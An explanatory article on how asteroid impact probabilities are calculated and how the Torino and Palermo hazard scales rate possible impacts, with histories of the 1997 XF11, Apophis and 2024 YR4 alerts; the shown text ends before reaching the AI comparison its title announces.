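# Impact-probability thresholds in planetary defense, and whether they fit AI catastrophe

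## How an asteroid's impact probability is calculated and why it changes

Planetary defense means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, calculating whether any of them will, and preparing to deflect them or evacuate people. Astronomers often discover an asteroid with a small chance of hitting Earth years or decades later, and further observations almost always rule out an impact. Since 1999, astronomers and space agencies have built rating scales and numerical thresholds that determine who is told about such an asteroid and when planning for a response begins. Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence would like something similar for AI catastrophe. The asteroid scales and thresholds all start from the impact probability, which is the chance that a given asteroid hits Earth on a given date, calculated from the orbits that fit the observations.

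### From a few nights of observations to a probability

A telescope image gives an asteroid's direction against the stars but not its distance. Describing an orbit takes six numbers, such as the asteroid's position and velocity in three dimensions at one moment. Drury, Gianotto and colleagues (2026), in *The ESA Meerkat Asteroid Guard*, explain that a short run of images determines four quantities, which are two coordinates on the sky and the rate at which each changes. The distance and the speed toward or away from the observer remain almost unconstrained. A small rock nearby can leave the same short track as a large one much farther away. Over the following nights the track begins to curve, and the curve narrows the range of possible distances.

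Software then searches for the orbit that best matches all the measured positions. In the simplest case it minimizes

Q = Σ (observed position − predicted position)² / σ²

where σ is the expected error of each measurement, so a sharp image counts for more than a smeared one. Orbits close to the best one fit the data nearly as well, and the observations cannot exclude them. The result is a cloud of possible orbits, dense around the best fit and thin at the edges.

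The cloud stretches as the software projects it forward. Suppose the observations leave the asteroid's orbital period uncertain by ten minutes. At 30 kilometers a second, the asteroid travels 18,000 kilometers in that time, so after one trip around the Sun it could be that far ahead of or behind its predicted position. After five trips, it could be off by 90,000 kilometers. The sideways uncertainty grows much less, so by the date of a close approach, the possible positions usually form a long, thin strip along the orbit.

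To see whether Earth lies in the strip, astronomers project it onto a plane through Earth's center, at right angles to the asteroid's incoming path. Earth is a disc on this plane, slightly larger than the real planet because gravity pulls passing asteroids inward. The disc's radius grows by a factor of √(1 + v²/u²), where v is Earth's escape velocity (11.2 kilometers a second) and u is the asteroid's approach speed. At 15 kilometers a second the factor is 1.25. The impact probability is the share of the strip that this disc covers, with the denser parts counting for more. Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, write it as an integral:

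P = ∫ q(x) dx, taken over the orbits x that hit Earth

where q(x) is the density of the cloud at orbit x.

The simplest way to estimate P is to draw 10,000 orbits at random from the cloud, run each one forward, and count how many hit Earth. If 100 do, P is 1%. But detecting a one-in-ten-million chance this way would take tens of millions of runs, and the monitoring centers have dozens of asteroids to process each day. They mostly use a faster method, in which software places sample orbits along the long axis of the strip and checks whether Earth lies between two neighbors. Aegis, the European system, follows each sample 100 years ahead and finds nearly every possible impact with a probability above roughly one in ten million, according to *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues, 2024).

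### Three systems that check one another

Three systems run these calculations every day. Sentry belongs to NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NEODyS began at the University of Pisa in 1999. The European Space Agency (ESA) relied on NEODyS until 2020 and now has its own system, Aegis.

The impact-monitoring systems Sentry and NEODyS exist because of a false alarm. In 1998 Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations, announced that a kilometer-sized asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028. His calculation was wrong even given the data he had, as D'Abramo (2010) notes in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*. A second group working separately can catch such a mistake before the public hears of it, and Sentry and NEODyS agreed early on to compare results in the more serious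 cases.

Much of the calculation depends on judgment, which is another reason to do it more than once. Analysts decide how much weight to give each measurement, which ones to discard, and how far to trust an observatory's clock. The three centers compared these choices in January 2025, as asteroid 2024 YR4 approached the level that calls for an official warning. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, lists the comparison among the lessons of that episode, along with having a backup if one center goes offline. Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025) report in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* that the results "aligned closely" despite differences in method.

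A company spun off from the Pisa group wrote Aegis, starting from the software behind NEODyS, although it has since changed how Aegis computes orbits and added a search step. All three systems also take their observations from the Minor Planet Center. Fenucci and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they call the results of Aegis completely independent of the other two. Agreement among the three systems is good protection against errors in the analysis but much weaker protection against bad measurements. The remedy for bad measurements is to have several observatories follow the same asteroid.

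### Why the probability rises and then drops to zero

An example with invented numbers shows how the impact probability usually rises before falling to zero. The asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a strip 100 Earth diameters long and narrower than Earth. Earth lies inside the strip and covers one hundredth of its length, so the impact probability is 1%. New observations halve the strip's length, and Earth is still inside. The asteroid's path hasn't changed, but Earth now covers one fiftieth of the strip, so the probability rises to 2%. Another observation shortens the strip again and leaves Earth outside it, so the probability falls to zero.

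Officials have to explain this whenever an asteroid makes the news. In *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent*, Smithsonian Magazine quoted Juan Cano of ESA as saying that the probability will keep increasing "until the moment when the Earth falls out of that uncertainty region".

Expecting the probability to rise from 1% to 2% does not justify announcing 2% now, because it may instead fall to zero. If new data halve the strip, the asteroid is equally likely to be in either half. There is a 50% chance that Earth's half remains and the probability doubles, and a 50% chance that the probability falls to zero, so the average is still 1%. If the new data remove only a tenth of the strip, the probability has a 90% chance of rising to 1.11% and a 10% chance of falling to zero, which also averages 1%. Because small rises like this are much more likely than a fall to zero,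 a harmless asteroid can look more dangerous for weeks before it is ruled out.

The general rule is that today's probability equals the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities:

E[p(tomorrow) | what is known today] = p(today)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The term applies here because, as MIT's *Entropy, Martingales and Finance*, a problem set for a probability course, explains, anyone who keeps revising an expectation correctly as information arrives produces a martingale. If astronomers expected their figure to rise on average, they would already have reason to raise it.

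So one in a hundred warnings issued at exactly 1% should end in an impact. The rule also limits how often a probability can climb. Suppose an asteroid's impact probability is p, and let r be the chance that it ever reaches some higher value q. If we record the probability when it first reaches q, or its final value if it never does, the average of the recorded values must still be p. The cases that reach q contribute at least r × q to that average, so r × q cannot exceed p, and r is at most p/q. An asteroid at 1% therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a one in fifty chance of reaching 50%.

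Repeated halving illustrates the limit. If 128 asteroids each have a 1-in-128 chance of impact, then on average 64 of them reach 1 in 64, 32 reach 1 in 32, and so on down to two that reach 50%, one of which hits.

The calculated probability depends on the error model, the assumptions about how large the measurement errors are and how they are distributed. If an observatory's clock runs slow and nobody corrects for it, the strip will be too short and in the wrong place, so the probability will be wrong. No asteroid large enough to matter reached a 1% impact probability between the Apophis alarm of 2004 and the end of 2024, so there are too few cases to check whether one in a hundred such warnings comes true.

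Very small asteroids offer a partial test of calculated impact probabilities, because some of them do hit. ESA's Meerkat system, which looks for impacts within days, gave an object about a meter across a 20% chance of impact after four observations spanning 24 minutes. It hit Earth on 4 September 2024. Drury and colleagues report that Meerkat has contributed to the alerts for all seven impactors that surveys discovered before impact since the system began work in 2021. The method can evidently identify real impacts when they are hours away, but these seven successes are little evidence about the accuracy of a 1% forecast for an impact decades away.

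### Size, energy and how often impacts happen

The damage from an impact depends mostly on its energy, usually measured in megatons. One megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT. If speed and density stay the same, the energy grows with the cube of the asteroid's diameter, so an asteroid twice as wide carries eight times the energy.

The best-measured case is the asteroid, about 20 meters wide, that broke up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. Nobody had detected it beforehand. It released about half a megaton of energy, and the shock wave shattered windows across the area and injured more than 1,600 people. A larger explosion over Tunguska, in Siberia, flattened some 2,000 square kilometers of forest in 1908. Scientists commonly estimate that the object was 50 to 60 meters across. Scaling up from Chelyabinsk, a 60-meter asteroid would carry 27 times the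 energy, or about 13 megatons, which is toward the upper end of the usual estimates for Tunguska. Such an explosion over a large city would be far more destructive than the one over Chelyabinsk.

The background rate is the average number of impacts per year of at least a given energy from all asteroids, known and unknown. Researchers often calculate it by diameter instead of energy, as *NEOMOD 3* (2024) does using a model of the whole population of near-Earth objects. The intervals below come from that model, and the energies are scaled from that of the Chelyabinsk meteor.

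| Diameter at least | Energy at that diameter | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.06 megatons | about 40 years |
| 30 m | 1.7 megatons | 860 to 1,200 years |
| 100 m | 60 megatons | 12,000 to 15,000 years |
| 140 m | 170 megatons | 19,000 to 24,000 years |
| 300 m | 1,700 megatons | 55,000 to 69,000 years |
| 1 km | 60,000 megatons | 570,000 to 660,000 years |

The top row is the least certain. Fireball records suggest that 10-meter objects arrive about every 10 years, four times as often as the model implies. In *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, Chow and Brown (2025) counted 14 objects wider than about 7.5 meters in 30 years of US government satellite data, or about one every two years, whereas telescope surveys suggest one every 20 to 40 years. They tested whether a larger asteroid had broken up near Earth and supplied the extra objects. They found no sign of a recent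 breakup and only weak evidence of an older one, so the gap remains unexplained.

An individual asteroid's size is also uncertain because astronomers usually infer it from brightness. *NEOMOD 3* divides near-Earth objects into a dark group and a bright group, with the bright group typically nearly six times as reflective. At the same apparent brightness and distance, a dark asteroid is about 2.4 times as wide as a bright one. If both have the same density and speed, the dark one carries about 14 times the energy.

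Background impact rates also give a rough idea of how often alarms should occur. If at least one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1% impact probability goes on to hit, 1% alarms can be at most a hundred times as frequent as impacts in the long run. Farnocchia uses this arithmetic to describe a 1% case like 2024 YR4 as a once-in-50-years event, since asteroids of its size hit about every 5,000 years.

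D'Abramo argues that background rates should determine a newly listed asteroid's impact probability, whatever figure the monitoring systems calculate. He divides the yearly number of real impacts in a size class by the yearly number of new asteroids for which the systems find any possible impact. For Apophis, whose calculated probability briefly stood at about 1 in 38, he gets less than one in a million. This seems right if one knows only an asteroid's size and that it is on the list. But the ratio is so low because most listed asteroids have minute probabilities, and treating a 1-in-38 case as typical ignores the observations that set it apart. The ratio would work better as a check on the whole list, since the average of the calculated probabilities should be about equal to it.

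### What waiting costs

More observations almost always settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth, but they are not always available. Surveys tend to find small asteroids as they pass close to Earth, when they are bright. Within weeks, an asteroid may become too faint for all but the largest telescopes or move into the daytime sky, and the next chance to see it can be years away.

Astronomers can sometimes refine an asteroid's orbit without waiting for new observations by finding a precovery, a sighting of the asteroid in an image taken before its discovery. This lengthens the stretch of observed orbit and so gives a much better value for the orbital period, which is where most of the uncertainty comes from. The 2004 alarm over Apophis ended with precoveries from three months before its discovery, as Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid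 2024 YR4*. A faint smudge wrongly identified as the asteroid will corrupt the calculated orbit. Farnocchia advises leaving these searches to trusted observers.

If astronomers find no old image of an asteroid, they have to wait for new observations, which leaves less time before a possible impact. Chesley and Spahr (2003), in *Earth Impactors*, invented an asteroid that was certain to hit Earth in February 2000 and calculated what Sentry would have reported after its discovery in December 1983. The true impact appeared after three days of data, at a tiny probability and among many impacts that would not happen. One of these false impacts, on the same date as the real one, also grew more likely for three weeks before further data ruled it out. The probability of the true impact rose for six months and had reached 7% when the asteroid disappeared into the daytime sky, almost 16 years before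 impact. Astronomers could not see it again for four years, and when they did, they confirmed the impact with 11 years left.

The push needed to deflect an asteroid is roughly inversely proportional to the time left, so the delay would have increased the required push by about 40% and used up years in which engineers could have built a spacecraft. Starting work at 7% would have saved those years, but by the rule above, engineers would be preparing for an impact that never comes in 93 of every 100 such cases.

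## The Torino Scale: a public rating from 0 to 10

The Torino Scale rates a possible asteroid impact from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, based on its probability and the energy it would release. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed it for the press and the public. Astronomers adopted it in June 1999, fifteen months after the false alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11.

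### The scare over 1997 XF11

By early March 1998, astronomers had tracked the asteroid 1997 XF11 for 88 days. Its best-fitting orbit passed within 30,000 miles (48,000 kilometers) of Earth's center in October 2028, according to Brian Marsden's press sheet, archived by Internet Scout. On 11 March, Marsden sent this result to astronomers and journalists, saying a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". He gave no probability because he had no software to calculate one. Astronomers guessed from the miss distance and its likely error that the chance of a collision might be as high as one in a thousand. The story made front pages around the world.

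Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) did have the software. Morrison (2003), in *2003 QQ47*, recounts that they had ruled out an impact in 2028 within two hours of the announcement. The strip of possible positions was long but very narrow, and it passed to one side of Earth. Marsden held to his statement until the next day, when a JPL team found the asteroid on films from 1990 and the improved orbit put the closest approach at 600,000 miles. Most newspapers therefore reported that new data had corrected the prediction. Chapman (1998), in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, objected that the old data had been enough, and that Marsden had not checked his result with colleagues before announcing it.

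In *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) replied that the publicity had led people to look for the 1990 films. He also argued that the 88 days of data allowed impacts in later years, with a probability of up to about 1 in 100,000. Chapman had written that the data excluded an impact in the foreseeable future. Marsden's critics were right about 2028, but he seems to have been right about the later years. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) lists possible impacts allowed by the same data, including eight between 2039 and 2048, the most likely of which had a probability of 1 in 50,000.

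Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* reports that NASA asked asteroid researchers to confer before they raised another alarm. Conferring would catch errors, but readers still would not know how worried to be about a correct impact probability of 1 in 50,000. *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005) reports that Binzel had already worked on this problem. He described a numerical rating to the astronomer Carl Sagan over dinner in 1992 and presented one at a United Nations conference in 1995, but the idea did not catch on.

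A second dispute in 1999 made the need more obvious. Andrea Milani's group in Pisa posted a paper showing that asteroid 1999 AN10 had a less than one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth decades later. Benny Peiser, a social anthropologist who ran an email newsletter about impacts, found the paper and accused the astronomers of a cover-up. Within little more than a year, the field had drawn criticism both for announcing a possible impact too loudly and for not announcing one.

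That June, a workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian) adopted a revised version of Binzel's scale. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) endorsed it on 22 July. MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters* reported that Binzel hoped to avoid a repeat of the New York Post's headline about 1997 XF11, "Kiss your asteroid goodbye". According to ESA's *Deep impact?* (1999), both 1997 XF11 and 1999 AN10 would briefly have rated 1 on the scale.

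### How probability and energy determine the level

Binzel's chart has impact probability on one axis and impact energy on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. Two of the boundaries between levels lie at fixed probabilities, 1% and 99%, and an impact above 99% counts as certain. Other boundaries lie at fixed energies. Anything under 1 megaton rates 0 whatever its probability, so the Chelyabinsk asteroid, at half a megaton, would have rated 0 even if astronomers had been certain it would hit. The boundaries at 100 megatons and 100,000 megatons roughly separate local, regional and global damage.

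The remaining boundaries slope across the chart, because a more energetic impact reaches a given level at a lower probability. With E as the energy in megatons and p as the impact probability, an asteroid of at least 1 megaton stays at level 0 as long as

(log₁₀E + 1)/3 + (log₁₀p + 2)/2 < 0

A 50-meter asteroid has an energy of about 8 megatons. The logarithm of 8 is 0.903, so the first term is 1.903/3, or 0.634. The asteroid leaves level 0 when the second term reaches −0.634, which happens when log₁₀p is −3.27. That is an impact probability of 0.054%, or about 1 in 1,900.

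The same condition can be rearranged to give the boundary probability directly:

p = 0.00215 / E^(2/3)

An impact with a thousand times the energy reaches this boundary at a hundredth of the probability. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 has the same slope but lies at probabilities 100 times higher. A third sloping line, 100 times higher again, marks the start of levels 5 and 6. The table applies these rules to three asteroids, with diameters scaled from Chelyabinsk as before.

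| Energy | Approximate diameter | Levels as the impact probability rises |
|---|---|---|
| 8 megatons | 50 m | 0, then 1 from 0.054%, 3 from 1%, 8 from 99% |
| 1,000 megatons | 250 m | 0, then 1 from 0.0022%, 2 from 0.22%, 4 from 1%, 5 from 22%, 9 from 99% |
| 1,000,000 megatons | 2.5 km | 0, then 1 from 0.00002%, 2 from 0.0022%, 6 from 0.22%, 7 from 1%, 10 from 99% |

No asteroid passes through every level as its rating rises. A 50-meter asteroid goes straight from 1 to 3 and then, if it is going to hit, from 3 to 8. Chesley and colleagues thought the scale suited specialists badly, partly because of these jumps and partly because two almost identical cases can fall on either side of a boundary. They proposed the Palermo Scale for professional use, but thought the same simplifications made Binzel's Torino Scale better for the public.

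They also noticed that the sloping lines can give small impacts a higher rating than large ones with the same average energy, meaning energy multiplied by probability. An 8-megaton asteroid reaches level 1 when that average is about 4,300 tons of TNT. A million-megaton asteroid doesn't reach level 1 until the average is 215,000 tons, 50 times as much. So a large asteroid can be rated 0 even when its average energy is greater than that of a small asteroid rated 1.

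In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel instead matched level 1 to the yearly chance of an impact of the same size from any asteroid, which is much lower for large impacts than for small ones. The match is still reasonable for the 50-meter asteroid. At one impact every 5,000 years, the yearly chance is 0.02%, so level 1 begins at a little under three times that chance.

### Who should respond at each level

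NASA CNEOS publishes the current wording, which assigns a response to most levels. Level 0 (white) requires no response. Level 1 (green) is a routine discovery that gives no cause for public attention or concern. Level 2, the first of three yellow levels, merits attention from astronomers but not from the public.

Levels 3 and 4 apply when the impact probability is at least 1%. An impact would cause local damage at level 3 and regional damage at level 4. Both levels merit attention from astronomers, and they are the lowest levels that merit attention from the public and officials if the possible impact is less than a decade away.

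Government planning starts at the three orange levels. At level 5, there is a serious threat of regional devastation. Astronomers urgently need to determine whether the asteroid will hit, and governments may need contingency plans if the possible impact is less than a decade away. At level 6, the possible catastrophe is global, and governments may need plans if it is less than three decades away. At level 7, the catastrophe would also be global and the probability is at least 1%, so international contingency planning is warranted for any impact date in the next century.

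The red levels, 8 to 10, are for certain collisions with local, regional and global effects. Their descriptions cover the damage and how often such impacts occur but recommend no response. By then, people presumably wouldn't need a public rating to decide whether to act, but those living near a predicted impact would still want to know what to do.

The wording of the middle levels includes time limits, but the number itself does not depend on the time left before impact. Chesley and colleagues point out that an impact 90 days away gets the same rating as one 90 years away. The scale covers only the next 100 years, and Binzel recommended that astronomers always report the date with the number. Apophis reached level 4 in December 2004 for a possible impact in 2029, which was too far off to merit public attention under the present wording. 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in January 2025 for a possible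 impact in 2032, which was near enough to merit it.

A ten-year limit is reasonable for deciding when to alert the public, since observations will probably rule out an impact in the meantime, but less so for deciding when to start work on a spacecraft. An earlier push can be smaller, so engineers gain most from starting while the object's rating is still too low to merit public attention.

### The rewording of 2005

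The original wording was more alarming. It described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring" and levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Binzel told Rayl that astronomers took "careful monitoring" to mean they should keep tracking the object, while members of the public took it to mean that scientists were worried.

In 2000 a small asteroid, 2000 SG344, appeared to have a 1 in 500 chance of hitting Earth in 2030. An impact would have released just over 1 megaton of energy, which put the asteroid almost exactly on the boundary of level 1. The IAU had set up a 72-hour technical review for such cases after the dispute over 1999 AN10. The reviewers checked the calculation properly and confirmed the figure on a Friday, and JPL and the IAU published it. Within hours new observations had ruled out the impact, but nobody was on duty over the weekend to correct the statements.

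The second asteroid, 2003 QQ47, was 1.2 kilometers wide and had a 1 in 909,000 chance of hitting Earth in 2014. The impact would have released about 350,000 megatons of energy, and at that energy a chance of about 1 in 2.3 million is enough for level 1. Britain's Near Earth Object Information Centre issued a press release on 2 September 2003, and newspapers ran stories about the end of the world. Observations had ruled out the impact by the end of that day.

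Binzel conceded that the ratings had frightened people, the opposite of what he intended. Yeomans, by then manager of NASA's near-Earth object program, was more concerned about the retractions. He told Adler (2005, *Impact risk scale revised*) that the program lost credibility when the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

Binzel and several colleagues rewrote the scale's text in consultation with other astronomers. They published the new version in a book chapter in late 2004, and the change was made public the following April. Level 1 became "normal", and levels 2 to 4 became "meriting attention by astronomers". The new text for levels 1 to 4 also states that further observations will very probably lower the rating to 0. The calculations behind the numbers did not change, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact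 risk*.

It is hard to tell how much the rewording helped. *Asteroid Scares* (Britt, 2003) reports that three other asteroids reached level 1 in 2003 without attracting any press attention, so the old label did not cause a scare by itself. A scare also occurred at level 0, in July 2002, when the BBC reported that asteroid 2002 NT7 was on a collision course with Earth. Reporters had taken the figures straight from the monitoring centers' web pages, and better wording for level 1 would have made no difference.

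Level 1 ratings have remained fairly common. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), an asteroid roughly 100 meters wide, 2025 FA22, reached level 1 in 2025 with impact odds of 1 in 8,300 before observations ruled out an impact. Only Apophis, 2024 YR4 and 2004 VD17 have gone above level 1. 2004 VD17 spent three months of 2006 at level 2 because of a possible impact in 2102. Even Peiser, writing in The Space Review's *Asteroid turns hot potato*, admitted that this rating caused little stir, though he put that down to the public being tired of doomsday predictions.

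### Peiser's objection and Marsden's ratio

Peiser wanted more than new wording. He objected to basing a public hazard rating on a few days of data. He told Britt (2005), in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, that the central issue in communicating these risks is the reliability of the observations and the urgency of the risk, not probability or size. He compared early impact warnings to issuing a flood warning whenever it starts to rain, on the grounds that the biblical flood began with rain too. He also opposed secrecy, saying in AFP's *Worried asteroid-watchers wrangle over alert system* (2003) that it would bring accusations of a cover-up and deprive other observers of the data they need for follow-up.

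Taken literally, the objection double-counts the uncertainty from scant data, because the impact probability already reflects how short the run of observations is. If the assumptions about measurement errors are right, a 1% probability means the same thing whether it comes from three nights of data or three years.

But Peiser has a point about the error assumptions. One bad measurement skews an estimate more when there are ten observations than when there are a thousand, and Chesley and colleagues wrote in 2002 that the calculated probabilities could be off by a factor of ten or more, though usually much less. He is also right that a figure from a few nights of data won't last long. The Torino Scale can put two asteroids at level 1 even if one will be easy to observe next week and the other will be out of sight for ten years. A newspaper can reasonably wait a week for a better figure on the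 first, but no one will have a better figure on the second for a decade.

Marsden, who had opposed the scale from the start, proposed replacing it with a ratio that he called the Purgatorio Ratio:

ratio = time spanned by the observations / time left until the first possible impact

Marsden told Adler that a possible impact with a ratio below 0.01 is "of no conceivable interest". Astronomers had observed 2003 QQ47 for six days, and the possible impact was ten and a half years away, which gives a ratio of 0.0016. Under his rule, nobody would have issued a press release. Astronomers would have had to follow the asteroid for more than five weeks to reach 0.01, and they ruled out the impact well before that.

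The rule would also have applied to Marsden's own announcement. In March 1998 he had 88 days of data on 1997 XF11, and the asteroid's 2028 approach was more than 30 years away, which gives a ratio of 0.008.

Most of the asteroids then listed would have dropped out of public discussion. In *2004 VD17, impact assessment scales, and a natural impact warning clearinghouse* (2006), Marsden counted 95 objects on JPL's risk page with ratios below 0.01. The ratio was 0.014 for 2004 VD17 and 0.062 for a possible Apophis impact in 2036. The ratio works quite well as a filter for journalists because it screens out the cases that new data are about to change.

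Marsden's ratio is a poor measure of danger because it includes neither the probability nor the size of the impact. It also rises as the impact date approaches, even if there are no new observations. Astronomers watched a tiny asteroid called 2004 FU162 for 45 minutes in 2004 and then lost it. Marsden noted that its ratio would still pass 0.01 three days before a possible impact in 2006. To deal with lost asteroids, he added a second ratio, the time spanned by the observations divided by the time since the first one. He then suggested combining both ratios with the impact probability and the energy needed for deflection, which made his alternative more complicated than the scale he wanted to replace.

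A low ratio could also mislead astronomers about where to point their telescopes. Suppose an asteroid might hit in 30 years and fades from view after two months. Its ratio never exceeds 0.006 in those two months, even though that is when observations with a large telescope would be most valuable. Marsden wanted astronomers to keep observing such objects, so his cut-off makes sense only as advice to the public.

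Binzel replied that a scientist still has to interpret a figure like 0.014, whereas the Torino Scale, which he called a "decoder ring", comes with the interpretation already written. That is a fair criticism of a bare number, but Marsden could have attached a sentence to each range of his ratio, as Binzel did with his levels. Consistency is a stronger defense of the Torino Scale. Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, point out that seismologists argued for years about how to measure earthquakes while the public went on using what looked like a single scale. They wanted astronomers to keep a single public scale too, adjusting its definitions out of public view if necessary. They also wanted astronomers to spell out what each group should do at each level, as the American Red Cross had done for terrorism alerts.

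Binzel also liked to compare the scale with earthquake magnitudes, but the comparison has limits. Plus Magazine's *Near miss or normal* observes that Californians know what a magnitude 6 earthquake feels like, but nobody has experienced a Torino 6. An earthquake's magnitude also describes an event that has already happened, while a Torino rating below 8 describes one that probably won't. The same Torino rating can also cover both a 2% and a 90% chance of impact.

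The defenders have the better case for keeping a public rating that includes probability and energy. Peiser's best point could be addressed by reporting when the next useful observations are due, alongside the date Binzel already wanted reported with every rating. The 2005 text partly addresses it by stating that new data will probably lower the rating, but doesn't say whether that will take a week or ten years.

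Some specialists in risk communication would drop probability altogether. A 2014 workshop of the International Asteroid Warning Network found that probabilistic scales are of limited value for non-experts and proposed the Broomfield Hazard Scale, which describes impact effects (IAWN, 2016). A description of the damage may well be easier to grasp, but on its own it would not distinguish a 50-meter asteroid with a 1 in 1,900 chance of hitting from one that is certain to hit. The Torino and Palermo scales remain the most widely used tools for rating impact risk, according to *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope Mission White Paper I* (2026).

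## The Palermo Scale: comparing one asteroid with the background rate

The Palermo Scale compares the chance of one possible impact with the chance that any asteroid of at least the same energy hits Earth by the same date. Chesley and colleagues published it in 2002 for specialists, who were finding possible impacts so often that they needed an automatic way to sort them.

### Why specialists wanted another scale

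The Torino Scale is of little use for ranking possible impacts, because nearly all of them rate 0. An astronomer with a few hours on a large telescope could not use it to choose among the hundreds of asteroids rated 0.

Two cases at level 1 can also be very different. 2000 SG344, with its 1 in 500 chance of hitting, was only about 40 meters wide. 2001 VK5 was nearly a kilometer wide and had a 1 in 110,000 chance of hitting in 2011. Multiplying energy by probability gives an average of 2,200 tons of TNT for 2000 SG344 and 590,000 tons for 2001 VK5. Their Palermo Scale values were far apart, at −2.59 and −0.62.

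The sharp boundaries between Torino levels can also give similar probabilities different ratings. When the three monitoring systems first found that 2024 YR4 might hit in 2032, their probabilities were all about 0.05% and differed by less than 20%, but two systems rated the asteroid level 1 and the third rated it level 0 (Borzych, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*). A 20% difference in probability changes a Palermo rating by only 0.08.

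Several people, including Binzel in his paper on the Torino Scale, had already suggested the comparison with the background rate, and Chesley and colleagues did not claim to have invented it. The Palermo Scale's name honors the Palermo observatory, where Giuseppe Piazzi discovered the first asteroid in 1801, and the conference where Chesley and colleagues presented the scale in 2001.

### Deriving the formula

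The derivation starts from the average energy of a possible impact, p × E, where p is the impact probability and E is the energy in megatons. It then needs the average energy that similar impacts deliver in the years before that date. For the background rate f, Chesley and colleagues used a simple curve:

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) per year

The background-rate curve gives one impact of at least 1 megaton every 33 years and one of at least 1,000 megatons every 8,400 years. The curve is a fit to estimates that Chapman and Morrison published in 1994, based largely on counts of craters on the Moon.

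Suppose "similar" means an energy between E/a and a × E, for some number a greater than 1. Adding up the energy of all background impacts in that range gives, per year,

background energy = 4 × (a^0.2 − a^(−0.2)) × f × E

Chesley and colleagues chose a = 1.865, which makes 4 × (a^0.2 − a^(−0.2)) equal to 1. Similar impacts are then those with between about half and nearly twice the energy. Over the T years until the possible impact, the background delivers f × E × T megatons on average. Dividing p × E by this cancels the energy and leaves

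Palermo rating = log₁₀ [ p / (f × T) ]

For all but small impacts, f × T is also roughly the chance that some asteroid delivers an impact of energy E or more within T years. The ratio therefore compares both two average energies and two probabilities. This result depends on the choice of a. A range from a tenth of E to ten times E would have lowered every rating by 0.58 without changing the order of the asteroids.

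A rating of −2 means the possible impact is 1% as likely as a background impact over the same period. At 0 the two are equally likely, and at +2 the possible impact is 100 times as likely. Astronomers can rate an asteroid with several possible impact dates by adding the ratios for those dates before taking the logarithm. Of the eight possible impacts by 1997 XF11 between 2039 and 2048, the highest rated −0.45, and all eight together rated −0.34.

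The ratings are given to two decimal places but are less exact than that. A tenfold error in the probability shifts the rating by a full point. Errors in the energy usually matter less. Dark asteroids are larger than they look but also tend to be less dense, so Chesley and colleagues could estimate most masses to within a factor of about two. An error of that size changes the rating by 0.24.

### How astronomers use the ratings

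According to NASA's explanatory page, *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, a potential impact rated below −2 has no likely consequences, one rated between −2 and 0 merits careful monitoring, and one rated above 0 generally merits some concern.

Chesley and colleagues had suggested finer divisions. They thought ratings below −5 would mostly interest people testing prediction software. Ratings from −5 to −3, which they expected several times a year, were for the specialists who organize observing campaigns. They thought members of the public who follow the subject should be able to find out about objects rated from −3 to −2. They expected moderate public interest in ratings above −2, and thought anything above 0 should certainly come to public attention.

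The monitoring centers check their work more carefully when a prediction rates above −2. Borzych reports that the first results for 2024 YR4 exceeded this level, so the three teams notified one another and verified the calculation before posting it. The margin was narrow, since a 0.05% chance of an 8-megaton impact eight years away rates −1.96. The International Astronomical Union's *Position Statement* (2001) sets a higher threshold for its own review and encourages astronomers to submit a prediction for confidential checking if it rates 0 or more.

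### Apophis and 2024 YR4

At its peak in December 2004, Apophis's chance of hitting Earth in April 2029 was 1 in 37. The background chance of an impact at least as energetic during the intervening 24 years was 1 in 472. The ratio of the two is 472/37, or 12.8, and its base-10 logarithm gives a Palermo rating of about 1.1. *Potential impact detection for Near-Earth asteroids* (Chesley, 2006) reports that no asteroid had rated so high before.

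2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, 7.84 years before the possible impact. An asteroid 56 meters wide arriving at 17 kilometers a second, as astronomers then estimated, carries about 8 megatons. The formula gives

f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) = 0.00568 per year, or one impact every 176 years

f × T = 0.00568 × 7.84 = 0.0446

rating = log₁₀ (0.031 / 0.0446) = −0.16

The *List of near-Earth potentially hazardous objects* gives 2024 YR4's highest rating as −0.18, which the formula would produce for an energy of 7.5 megatons. So 2024 YR4 never reached the background level, even though its impact probability was higher than that of Apophis. Small impacts are much more common than large ones, and the formula treats them as even more common than they are.

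A study led by Peter Brown found that explosions like Tunguska happen every 400 to 1,000 years, where earlier estimates had put them at about one a century, as Spaceflight Now's *Study reduces risks of asteroid impact* reported. His fit to satellite records of exploding meteors is f = 0.00737 × E^(−0.9). At 8 megatons that means one impact every 880 years, and the rating of 2024 YR4 becomes

log₁₀ [0.031 / (0.00113 × 7.84)] = +0.54

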